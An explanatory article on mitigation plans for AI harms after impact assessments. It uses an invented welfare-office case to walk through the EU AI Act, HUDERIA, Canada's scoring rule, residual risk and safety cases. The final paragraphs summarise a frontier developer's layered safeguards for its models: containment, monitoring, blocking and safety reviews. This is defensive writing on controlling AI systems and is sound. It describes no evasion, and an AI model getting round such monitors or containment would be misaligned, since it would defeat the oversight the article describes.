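# Mitigation plans for AI harms: human oversight, transparency to users and accountability after an impact assessment

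## From an assessed impact to a plan of action

A mitigation plan for an AI system records what an organisation will do about the harms the system may cause. For each harm, it lists a measure, the person responsible, a date, and a way to check that the measure works. The plan follows from an impact assessment, a structured study of whom the system may harm, how, how badly and how likely, carried out before or during use. Both documents matter most for systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or pick out benefit claims for investigation, where a wrong output can deprive a person of a job, a loan or a month's rent.

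An impact assessment produces a list of possible harms, each with a rating. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a non-binding guide from the European human rights organisation, sets out the list in four columns: the area of concern (a right, for instance), the harm that may occur, the result of the assessment, and the approach to mitigation. The plan begins with the last column. Assessors tend to record what they can measure, which may differ from the harm itself. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment in several fields, gives a hiring example in which the measured impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. Some harms don't come from errors at all, so accuracy figures won't show them. For example,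 facial recognition that works exactly as its makers intended can still frighten people away from a demonstration.

Impact assessment is much older than its use for AI. United States law has required environmental assessments of federal projects since 1970, and privacy assessments date from the mid-1990s, as Mantelero notes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). Companies also adopted human rights assessments, though according to Mantelero they mostly did so after a situation had become critical. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to automated decisions by public agencies. They wanted agencies to assess a system before acquiring it, publish the result, take comments, admit outside researchers and give affected people a way to challenge what the agency had failed to fix. Proposals multiplied quickly.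 In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) reviewed 181 documents and found 38 usable AI impact assessments that were public by August 2021. Of these, 16 came from academic institutions and only 5 from companies or industry bodies, and there was no settled agreement on content or method. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 then made assessment a legal duty for some users of high-risk systems. The Council of Europe is still adding to its own method, and its Committee of Ministers approved the risk-analysis resources of the *HUDERIA Model* (2026) in February 2026.

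### Severity and probability

The severity of a harm has three components: scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the consequence is for the person who suffers it. Scope is how many people the harm affects and for how long. Reversibility is how fully those people can be restored to their previous position or an equivalent one. Probability, the likelihood that the harm will occur, is rated separately.

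This vocabulary comes from business and human rights, particularly the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A conventional risk calculation multiplies severity by probability, so a very small chance of wrongful arrest can score the same as a frequent nuisance. The UN guide gives severity the most weight, though probability may help an organisation decide which harms to tackle first. The drawback is that organisations spend effort on harms that are unlikely to happen. The Council of Europe treats the two ratings more evenly, using both to set priorities and letting each organisation choose whether to combine them by formula, matrix or judgement.

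Some schemes tie duties directly to the impact rating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of law and practice, describes one that sorts systems into four levels by the reversibility and duration of their impacts, the vulnerability of the people affected, and the recourse available. Obligations increase with each level, and the highest requires peer review, publication and a human in the loop. A lenient rating can therefore save an organisation a good deal of work, which is one reason to ask who assigned it.

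### An invented welfare office

In an invented example, a city welfare office receives 20,000 applications for benefits a year. It buys a tool that scores each application for signs of error and flags 2,000 of them, or 10%, for investigation. Of the flagged applications, 500 contain a real error and 1,500 do not, so three in four flags are wrong. Each flag delays payment by six weeks while an investigator reviews the file. These numbers stay the same wherever the example returns.

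The proportions are plausible. A 2024 *Guardian* report listed in the AI Incident Database describes an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used on housing benefit claims. About two-thirds of the claims it marked as high risk were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were wrongly investigated.

The scale of the harm from a six-week delay depends on the household. A family with savings will find it annoying, but one without them may miss the rent, borrow at a bad rate or run short of food. Assessors using the Council of Europe's questions consider the people who would suffer a harm most acutely, and welfare applicants are more likely than most to have no savings. "Serious" seems the right rating, though far worse delays have happened. Stevens's *Risky business* quotes the British MP Kate Osamor, who told Parliament in January 2022 that 29 constituents had lost their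 payments of universal credit (the UK's main working-age benefit) while officials reviewed them for suspected fraud, in the worst case for 11 months.

The scope of the harm is 9,000 weeks of delayed payment a year, because 1,500 applicants whose applications were in order each wait six weeks. The other 500 also wait, but the office has found a reason to check their applications. The total doesn't show how the delays are distributed. If the tool flags people for irregular earnings or frequent changes of address, most of the wrong flags may fall on a few groups, so an assessor needs a breakdown by group.

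The harm is only partly reversible. The office can pay the missing six weeks in full, which will more or less resolve the matter for many applicants, but it cannot undo an eviction. Under the UN guide's strict test, money counts towards reversibility only so far as it restores people to where they were.

Wrongful delays are almost certain for the office as a whole, since at these rates about 1,500 of its 20,000 applicants will face one every year. A careless assessor could rate the harm "unlikely" because each applicant's chance of a wrongful delay is only 7.5%. That would discount the same harm twice, since scope already accounts for the number of people affected. The sensible entry is a harm that is serious in scale, affects 1,500 people a year, is only partly reversible and is almost certain to occur.

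### What mitigation is, and what it is not

Mitigation is action that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The United Nations guide distinguishes mitigating a risk, which lowers the chance that the harm will occur, from mitigating an impact, which reduces its extent. Any impact that remains calls for remedy. In the welfare office, a better tool with 700 wrong flags would mitigate the risk. A provisional payment during the investigation would mitigate the impact, because fewer applicants would go without money, although just as many would come under suspicion.

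Assessment does neither of these things. An office that counts its 1,500 wrongful delays, rates them and publishes the figure has useful information, but this alone won't shorten the wait for next year's applicants. Mantelero sees a change in the law on this point. A traditional human rights assessment listed problems and possible solutions and left the company to decide what to do, whereas the AI Act requires the organisation to use the results to prevent or reduce risk.

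Compliance, meaning conformity with a rule, also differs from mitigation, although the two overlap. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private users of credit and insurance scoring, to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover the people affected, the specific risks, the oversight measures and the arrangements for when something goes wrong. The welfare office could complete every part accurately and still delay 1,500 sound applications. It could also cut the delay to one week even if no rule required it.

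Under the AI Act's general standard of "acceptable" risk, a risk may remain high even after mitigation if the expected benefits justify it. Mantelero accepts that reasoning for hazardous industries but argues that it cannot extend to fundamental rights, which the law may restrict only when necessary and proportionate. By that argument, the money the tool saves would not by itself excuse the delays.

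The plan's content also depends on whose risk it addresses. The UN guide defines human rights risk as risk to people, separate from the lawsuits or bad publicity that an organisation may face as a result. If the office's lawyers wrote the plan to limit liability, it might consist largely of disclaimers on the application form, which would not speed up payments to applicants.

The mitigation hierarchy is the order of preference for dealing with a harm, from avoiding it to reducing it, restoring the people affected and, last, compensating them. Compensation comes after the harm and does not make it less frequent. Paying the six weeks of arrears restores what the applicant was owed, while paying for a lost tenancy is compensation, which the office would be paying because all the earlier steps had failed.

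### Who can prevent a harm, and who sees it

Any mitigation plan involves four parties. The provider is the organisation that develops the AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, here a software company. The deployer uses the system in its own work, here the welfare office. The overseer is a person the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene, such as a caseworker who reviews flags. The affected person is someone the system helps to make decisions about, here an applicant. Most applicants will never see the tool or learn its name.

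The provider, the office, the caseworker and the applicant differ in what they know about the tool's harms and what they can do about them. The provider can retrain the model but may know the tool only through test data. The office can change what happens after a flag and eventually learns which investigations found nothing, but it does not see the applicant's overdraft or the landlord's letter. A caseworker sees one file at a time, so has trouble noticing that three flags in four are wrong. The applicant sees the full harm immediately but cannot change the system.

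The law only partly connects these pieces. Under the AI Act, the provider has to consider fundamental rights in its risk management, and certain deployers have to carry out the Article 27 assessment. Mantelero points out that deployers need information from the provider to do this assessment properly, that the Act's provisions on sharing it are vague, and that a clear duty to disclose it would have worked better. The welfare office may therefore have to assess a tool when its only source for the error rates is a sales brochure.

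A British case shows the same gap between two arms of one government. According to IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires*, the tax authority HMRC checked over six million families' records against travel data held by the Home Office and other public bodies, looking for child benefit claimants who had left the country. Early trials flagged about 2,600 cases, and officials estimated that the trials had prevented some £17 million in overpayments. After the national roll-out, HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 claimants between August and October 2025, including families who had only been on short holidays. This was data matching, but knowledge would be divided in the same way with an AI tool. HMRC could stop the payments, other agencies held the travel records, and the families knew they were at home. The £17 million estimate measured savings to the government, so officials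 could not have learned from it how many families had gone without their benefit.

### Three kinds of measure, and the choice to change the system

Most plans draw on three kinds of measure. Human oversight is a check on the system's outputs, as when a caseworker with enough time, information and authority reviews a flag before it delays a payment. Transparency changes what people know, as when an applicant learns from a letter that a tool flagged the claim and which entry looked wrong. Accountability changes organisations' incentives and duties by requiring a named party to explain its conduct to another party that can judge it and impose consequences.

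Human oversight, transparency and accountability all leave the system in place, so it is easy to forget that the organisation could change the system or do without it. The International Association for Impact Assessment, whose definition Stahl and colleagues adopt, describes assessment as taking place while there is still a chance to modify or abandon a proposal. The Council of Europe's "zero questions" apply this idea by asking whether AI suits the problem, whether existing methods would handle it better, and whether the organisation has the people and money to manage the risks, among other things. The Council returns to these questions in its guide once the mitigation plan has taken shape, which makes sense because nobody knows what adequate safeguards would involve until then.

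Timing affects how realistic the option is. Reisman and colleagues place the assessment before the contract because concerns are easier to negotiate then, but they warn that some systems never go through procurement. For example, the data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After its existence became public, the mayor's office declined to renew the agreement.

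An organisation can also keep the software and change how it acts on the output. The Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend universal credit payments automatically when its fraud detector marked an account as suspicious, but it has dropped that policy, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. Trendall (2026) found in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the fraud detection technology was still in use, and still disputed, five years after its launch.

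The welfare office could do the same and pay applicants while it investigates. The tool would still be wrong 1,500 times a year, but those mistakes would no longer delay anyone's money. However, the office would overpay some of the 500 applicants whose files do contain errors, and recovering the difference would cause hardship too. To decide whether to drop the tool altogether, the office still needs to find out how many errors a random check would uncover. If investigators picked 2,000 applications at random and found 100 errors, the tool would find five times as many for the same work. If they found close to 500, the office would be paying for a tool that does no better than chance.

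## What a mitigation plan contains and how measures are chosen

If the welfare office keeps its tool, it has to decide what to do about 1,500 wrongful delays a year and record the decision in a mitigation plan, so that someone can later check whether it worked. The Council of Europe's assessment method, HUDERIA, ends with a guide to writing such a plan. The guide is voluntary, but it overlaps with binding rules in the European Union, Canada and the United States.

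### The plan in the HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe starts with scoping, in which the team reviews every harm it has found, with input from affected people where appropriate, and maps how the harms depend on each other and on the circumstances of the people concerned. In the welfare office, a delayed payment can lead to missed rent and then eviction, so a measure that prevents the delay also prevents the missed rent and eviction that could follow from it.

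The team then ranks the harms by severity and probability, which matters most when it cannot tackle them all at once. It also considers urgency, because some harms become harder to reverse if the organisation waits, especially for vulnerable people. A family about to miss the rent would come before an applicant with savings, even though both face the same six-week wait. The team must also check its legal obligations, since the law may determine whether a harm is permissible at all and what remedies people have.

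To choose measures, the team can use the mitigation hierarchy, changing either the system or the way people build and use it. In the welfare office, the four levels could mean:

- Avoid: stop withholding money because of a flag.
- Mitigate: limit each investigation to two weeks.
- Restore: pay the arrears and help a family to get its tenancy back.
- Compensate: provide money or help in kind, but only when the other approaches are neither possible nor effective.

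Before launch, only avoiding and mitigating are relevant, because the system has not yet harmed anyone. Once it is in use, the office may need all four levels at once. A measure's level also depends on which harm the team is considering. For example, paying applicants during the investigation avoids the delay but not the suspicion.

The finished plan describes the measures and identifies who is responsible for carrying them out and monitoring them. Where appropriate, it also gives affected people an accessible outline of their remedies. The Council suggests checking first whether existing complaint and accountability procedures cover the AI system. It also recommends documenting the system and giving people information they can use in proceedings, because an applicant can hardly dispute a score without knowing what went into it.

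The last element is review. The team reassesses the plan when the data, the model or the purchasing arrangements change, and after harmful incidents. Outside events also prompt a review. For example, if the government changed how employers report earnings, a tool trained on the old records might start flagging people whose circumstances had not changed.

The Council of Europe has finished only part of the HUDERIA Model, the practical tools that go with the method. Its AI committee adopted the resources for risk analysis in November 2025, according to *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). Ministers approved them in February 2026, though the Council's formal decision recorded only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" them. The Council's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) set a deadline of the end of 2026 for guidance on consulting affected people and on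 roles, and the end of 2027 for guidance on procurement, a report on interoperability, and templates. None of these parts is specifically about the mitigation plan. The templates would probably help most with it, but according to the Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee decided in April 2026 to put off discussing them until the other parts were further along. For now, organisations have to design their own format.

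### What binding rules require

The EU's AI Act divides the work of mitigation between provider and deployer. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider of a high-risk system to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

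This order resembles the top half of the HUDERIA hierarchy, but it does not extend to restoring or compensating people after a harm. Under this order, a warning in the manual would not be enough if the welfare tool's provider could feasibly correct how the tool handles irregular earnings.

The deployer's duties come closer to that. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires the fundamental rights impact assessment to describe the processes in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, the affected groups, the risks to them and the oversight measures. The assessment must also set out what the deployer will do if those risks occur, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

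The deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products, and update the assessment when something in it changes. The assessment is incomplete as a mitigation plan because Article 27 does not require indicators, targets for reducing the harm or deadlines for the measures.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply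 by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The welfare office's tool could therefore have another 32 months after December 2027 to comply, during which 4,000 more applicants would face wrongful delays at the present rate.

The European Union also made the assessment easier to complete by letting a deployer copy or cross-reference relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, the privacy study that EU law already requires for risky data processing. But a study of how the office handles personal data may contain little about missed rent.

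Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The result places the system at one of four impact levels, and Appendix C of the directive sets the requirements for each. The table shows the main requirements as of April 2024. The government reviews the directive every two years, so some details may have changed.

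| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical impact | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert, or specifications published in a peer-reviewed journal | As for Level II | At least two experts, or specifications published in a peer-reviewed journal |
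| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As for Level III |
| Human involvement | System may decide without a person | System may decide without a person | People can intervene during the process, and a person makes the final decision | As for Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on design and function | Documentation and training courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
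| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain decisions also grows. At the bottom of the scale, a department publishes a general explanation of common results. Higher up, it must explain its decision to each client it refuses a benefit or service.

The welfare tool would fall between Levels II and III. Most delays are short and the office can pay the money later, but an eviction is hard to reverse. At Level II the tool could stop payments by itself, while at Level III a person would have to make the final decision. The choice of level therefore depends largely on whether the assessor considers the typical applicant or one who loses a home.

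Some Canadian duties are the same at every level. The department must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. If the department licenses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test that software. The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for these duties, unless the head of the department names someone else.

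US federal agencies apply one threshold instead of four levels. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor for adverse effects, train operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

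### Tracing the harm to find a measure

The welfare office cannot learn from these rules which measure would work best against its delays. A list of possible measures can help a little. The one annexed to the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), for example, may include something a team had overlooked. But people choosing from a list may pick what is cheap or familiar. It is safer to trace how the harm comes about, find the points where someone could interrupt it, and ask which measure acts at each point.

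In the welfare office, an applicant reports irregular earnings and the tool flags the application. The office stops the payment. The file then waits for an investigator, who finds nothing wrong, and the money arrives six weeks late. By then the household may have missed the rent. At present this adds up to 9,000 weeks of wrongful delay a year, and there are several places to intervene:

- The provider could improve the score. If retraining reduced the wrong flags from 1,500 to 700, the total would fall to 4,200 weeks.
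- The office could hire investigators. If each file took two weeks, the total would be 3,000 weeks.
- A caseworker could check each flag in the first week. If the caseworker cleared 600 of the wrong flags, those applicants would wait one week and the other 900 would wait six, making 6,000 weeks.
- The office could pay applicants while it investigates. The wrongful delay would fall to zero.

Informing an applicant by letter that a tool flagged the application would not by itself change any of these totals. The letter could shorten the delay if it identified the doubtful entry and the applicant could clear it up by sending a payslip.

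These results depend most on the assumption about how many wrong flags caseworkers would clear. If they cleared 1,400, early review would bring the total down to 2,000 weeks and do better than hiring investigators. The office should test the review on a sample of files before relying on it. It should also compare costs, including the overpayments that would result from paying everyone during the investigation.

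Human oversight and notices to users are no use when the harm is the system's purpose. The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, for example, ban systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Human review or a notice to the victim would not stop that abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a general image generator but not its purpose, the provider breaks the ban only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

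Human review can also come too late to prevent a harm when a system acts quickly. A fraud filter may block a bank card at a supermarket till in under a second, and a person who reviews the decision an hour later cannot help the customer who has already left without food. The bank could instead let small purchases through or make the filter less sensitive. The welfare office has time for a caseworker to read the file before the payment stops, which can prevent the delay. A review in week four may be too late to help with the rent.

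Other harms build up across several systems. HUDERIA includes a question about whether a system could do wider damage alongside others with a similar function. If separate tools flagged the same person for housing support, tax credits and welfare, that person could lose three payments at once, while each caseworker would see only one ordinary delay. Preventing this would require the agencies to coordinate, for example by agreeing not to stop more than one payment at a time.

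### Two rows of a plan

The table below shows two entries in the welfare office's plan. For the second, suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants have irregular earnings and that they receive 900 of the 1,500 wrong flags.

| | Wrongful delay | Unequal burden |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Each year, 1,500 applicants whose applications are in order wait six weeks for their money | People with irregular earnings are a fifth of applicants but receive three-fifths of the wrong flags |
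| Cause | The office stops payment as soon as the tool flags an application | The tool treats monthly changes in earnings as a sign of error |
| Measure | Pay during the investigation; a caseworker may stop a payment only after recording specific evidence of an error | The provider retrains the tool without this signal; the office tests the new version on last year's closed files |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of data, who can refuse the new version |
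| Indicator | Weeks of payment withheld from applicants later cleared, now 750 a month | Wrong flags per 100 applicants, now 22.5 for those with irregular earnings and 3.75 for the rest |
| Trigger | Above 75 weeks in any month, the office suspends all further payment stops until it has found the cause | If one group's rate is more than twice the other's in any quarter, the office replaces the scores with random checks |
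| Date | In force by 1 March 2027; first check on 1 June, after the March investigations have ended | New version tested by 30 June 2027; first quarterly check on 30 November |

The office has added the cause to HUDERIA's four columns, because the measure should follow from the cause. It has also added the details needed to check the plan.

The owner of a measure needs the power to make it happen. The provider's engineers will retrain the tool, but the office does not manage them, so it assigns ownership to someone who can reject a poor version. This works only if the contract allows rejection. A caseworker would be a bad owner for either row because caseworkers do not control the software or the payment rules.

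The indicator should measure the harm. The office could report that it had trained every caseworker and sent every letter while applicants still waited six weeks. Data on weeks of withheld payment is harder to collect, because the office has to wait for investigations to end, but it shows whether people received their money. Without an agreed limit as the trigger, managers could call 200 weeks of wrongful delay in a month good progress from 750. The limit is easier to set before anyone has a poor result to defend.

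The plan needs the second row even if the first measure succeeds. People with irregular earnings would no longer wait for their money, but they would still face needless investigations at six times the rate of other applicants. The plan also needs a row for the debts of applicants whom the first measure overpays, perhaps with a monthly limit on what the office can recover.

### Graded duties and a floor of rights

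A plan this detailed takes time, and it would be excessive for software that sorts the office's incoming post. The case for graded duties is that organisations should put the most effort into the worst risks. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise argues that obligations under the Act should depend on how severe and how uncertain a risk is. It draws on precaution, proportionality and the safety-regulation principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle generally means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. The welfare office would have to speed up its investigations if that took two more investigators, but probably not if it took two hundred.

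The argument for a floor is that people are owed some things whatever the rating. Mantelero's objection to weighing fundamental rights against expected benefits supports this argument. An applicant whose payment the office wrongly stops has the same claim to a hearing whether the tool makes 15 such mistakes a year or 1,500. Grading can also disadvantage small groups, because a harm that affects few people scores low on scope even if it ruins them. In addition, the organisation that assigns the rating is often the one that would have to pay for the safeguards.

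Most of the existing rules combine the two approaches. The US minimum practices apply to high-impact systems, but officials can waive them. HUDERIA adjusts the amount of work to the risk, but countries that have joined the Council of Europe's AI treaty must meet the treaty's requirements whichever method they use. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit some AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, but only where other product law provides equal or better protection. Canada requires departments to offer recourse at every level but to give notice only from Level II up, so Level I clients can challenge a decision but may not be told that a machine made it.

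Separating the controls on a system from what a person is owed resolves much of the disagreement. The number of expert reviewers, the amount of training and the seniority of the approving official can all vary with the risk without depriving anyone of a hearing. It is harder to justify varying the hearing itself, or the correction of a mistake. A requirement that a human make the decision is hard to classify because it can be either a control or something a person is owed. Canada's directive treats it as a control and requires it from Level III. Someone who considers it a right would require it at Level I as well, even if a person's decisions were no more accurate than the machine's.

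## Residual risk: how much a planned measure may be counted

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned measures have had their actual effect. When the welfare office writes its plan, it can only forecast this, because it doesn't yet know whether the measures will work. Suppose it expects a first-week check by caseworkers to clear 600 of the 1,500 wrong flags, reducing wrongful delay from 9,000 weeks a year to 6,000. Recording 6,000 weeks as the residual risk would assume that the check works as expected.

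### Listed, in place and effective

Plans often do not distinguish between the claims that a measure is listed, that it is in place, and that it reduces harm, although each claim needs different evidence.

The office needs staffing records and logs of caseworkers opening the files to show that the check is in place, because the plan only lists it. If half the posts stayed empty and half the flags went unchecked, caseworkers would clear about 300 wrong flags, and the delay would total 7,500 weeks.

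To show that the check reduces harm, the office has to find out what happened to applicants. Caseworkers might open every file on time but clear only 100 wrong flags, perhaps because the files rarely contain the payslip needed to check the flag. The logs would show no problem, but applicants would still face 8,500 weeks of wrongful delay. The office also needs a comparison, since the total delay could fall just because fewer people applied that year.

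None of this evidence about outcomes exists before launch, so anyone rating the system then has to decide how much credit to give measures that may not be in place yet. The Canadian government has a fixed rule for this.

### The Canadian scoring rule

Canadian federal departments find a system's impact level by completing a questionnaire, described on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. A department can take 15% off its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (in practice, 62 points), but nothing if it earns less.

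The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

Suppose the welfare tool belonged to a federal department and had a raw score of 92, or 54% of the maximum. It would be at Level III, which requires a person to make the final decision. With 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 78.2, or 46%, and the tool would move to Level II, but with 61 points it would stay at Level III. A single mitigation point could therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision.

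The deduction matters only for raw scores near the bottom of a level. The published percentage bands leave small gaps, such as the one between 50% and 51%, so the table below rounds to the nearest whole per cent.

| Level before the deduction | Raw scores in the level | Raw scores that can drop one level | Share of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 44 to 85 | 44 to 50 | 7 of 42 |
| III | 86 to 127 | 86 to 100 | 15 of 42 |
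| IV | 128 to 169 | 128 to 150 | 23 of 42 |

No system can drop two levels. But because the deduction is 15% of the raw score, it removes more points from riskier systems, with 6.6 points removed at a raw score of 44 and 22.5 at 150. It can lower more than half of the possible Level IV scores to Level III.

### What earns the points

Departments earn mitigation points for their answers about measures, whatever effect the measures have. One example is a published assessment from Canada's employment department, which had a backlog of unemployment benefit recalculations. About 300,000 of these arise each year. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close the files where the model predicted no change.

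In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department earned two points for having a process for challenging decisions, two for letting staff override the system and one for logging overrides. It would have earned the same five points if no officer had ever overridden the system. In a free-text box, which earned no points, the department reported that the model identified claims with no change at a rate of 90% and that the worst error would be to close the file of someone owed more money. It also described its random manual spot checks in free text, although they are probably its best chance of finding the people the model missed.

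Even the 90% figure is ambiguous. It could mean that the model found 90% of the claims that needed no change, or that 90% of the files it marked "no change" needed none. On the first reading, the number of people who lost money cannot be calculated from the figure. On the second, one in ten of the closed files would have led to a different benefit.

The measures did not change the level in this case. The raw score of 30 already meant Level I, and the 29 mitigation points were too few for the deduction.

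The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for a mitigation question, because the department gets no credit for a measure it is unsure about. But on a risk question, a department that hasn't investigated a danger scores as if the danger were small. Departments should have documentary evidence ready for their answers, but they only have to provide it on request.

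The measures that the directive then requires at each level do not change the level. A department can change it only by completing a new assessment with updated information. This prevents a loop in which a system moves from Level III to Level II because a person now makes the final decision, and the directive then no longer requires that person. The deduction allows a weaker form of this loop, because points for permitting human override help a system reach a level at which no human has to decide.

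### The case for a simple rule

An advantage of the rule is that outsiders can check the result. The tool is open source, and according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, the questionnaire takes at least 35 minutes and ends with a detailed explanation of the score. Because the final results are public, a journalist or a claimants' group can read the answers, recalculate the score and ask whether the appeal process exists. Few people outside government could check a hundred-page technical argument this way.

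The rule also encourages departments to act early. They complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when adding an audit trail or an appeal route is still cheap, and again before launch to confirm that their answers match the system they built. The second assessment can expose a measure that was listed but never put in place. The rule could not fairly require measured results at the design stage, because there is no system to measure yet. The credit is also modest, at 15% and one level at most.

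These arguments support giving some credit before launch. They are weaker once the system has been running for a year and the department knows how many people it wrongly turned down. Departments already have to update their assessments on a schedule, so the government could make the deduction provisional and let departments keep it only if the results confirm their answers. As things stand, it would be a mistake to read the welfare tool's 46% as its residual risk, because the percentage determines which duties apply and there could still be 1,500 wrongful delays.

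### When two checks miss the same cases

A plan usually contains several measures, and adding up their separate effects can exaggerate their combined effect. Suppose the office adds two checks on each flag, a caseworker who reads the file and a program that scores it again. Each check alone would catch half of the 1,500 wrong flags.

If their misses are independent, the program catches half of the 750 wrong flags that the caseworker misses, and 375 remain. If both miss the same 750, the program adds nothing and 750 remain. In the best case each catches exactly what the other misses, and none remain. The program's overall success rate is 50% in all three cases, so the office cannot work out the residual risk from that rate. It needs to know how many of the caseworker's misses the program catches:

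wrong flags remaining = 1,500 × share the caseworker misses × share of those misses that the program also misses

Two checks can miss the same cases even when neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. In the office's figures, 900 of the wrong flags fall on people with irregular earnings and 600 on everyone else. Suppose each check catches 30% of the wrong flags in the irregular-earnings group and 80% of the rest. Each check then catches 750 of the 1,500. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 441 wrong flags on people with irregular earnings and 24 on everyone else, a total of 465.

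The total is only somewhat worse than 375, but the distribution is much worse. People with irregular earnings received 60% of the wrong flags before the checks and 95% afterwards. The ratio of their wrong-flag rate to that of other applicants rose from six to more than 70. The office could report that wrong flags had fallen by more than two-thirds while the second row of its plan, on unequal burden, was failing.

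Two checks can miss the same errors for several reasons. Both may rely on the same incomplete file. The developers may have trained the program on past caseworkers' decisions, so that it repeats those caseworkers' mistakes. A caseworker who can see the program's score may defer to it. Two caseworkers with the same guidance and backlog will tend to rush and overlook the same details.

The office can measure the overlap by running both checks separately on the same sample of closed files and counting the wrong flags that both let through. If there are many, a third reading of the same file is unlikely to help much. Asking the applicant for a payslip probably would, because it adds information that neither check had.

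### Arguing from evidence: the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk of a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used them for decades. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the usual process. The designers define the boundaries of the system they are responsible for, state the conditions in which it will operate, assess the likelihood and severity of the risks, and develop mitigations. They then gather evidence that the system is acceptably safe under those conditions, and keep the argument up to date until the system is retired.

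The result can depend on where the boundary of the case is. If the software company draws it around the welfare tool's score, the six-week delay falls outside, because the office's payment rules cause the delay. The company could then correctly argue that its software doesn't withhold anyone's money. A useful case would have to include the tool, the caseworkers and the payment rules together.

For the plan in the previous section, the office's main claim could be that it will withhold no more than 75 weeks of payment a month from applicants it later clears. This claim depends on several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Payment records would show whether payments continue after a flag. A sample of files would show whether caseworkers stop payments only when they have recorded specific evidence of an error, and closed investigations would show how often that evidence was wrong. The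 office would also have to state its assumptions, for example that employers will keep reporting earnings in the same way, because the argument fails if an assumption does. On the Canadian questionnaire, by contrast, the office could earn its points by answering "yes" to the question about overrides.

OpenAI has begun to apply this approach to its most capable models. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on such models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out the safeguards that this documentation would have to justify. According to a Japanese news report on the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before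 the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

The document describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as its developers intend, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behaviour. How much OpenAI relies on each depends on the stage. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on blocking misuse. Unlike a flat 15% deduction, this approach gives a measure different weight in different circumstances.

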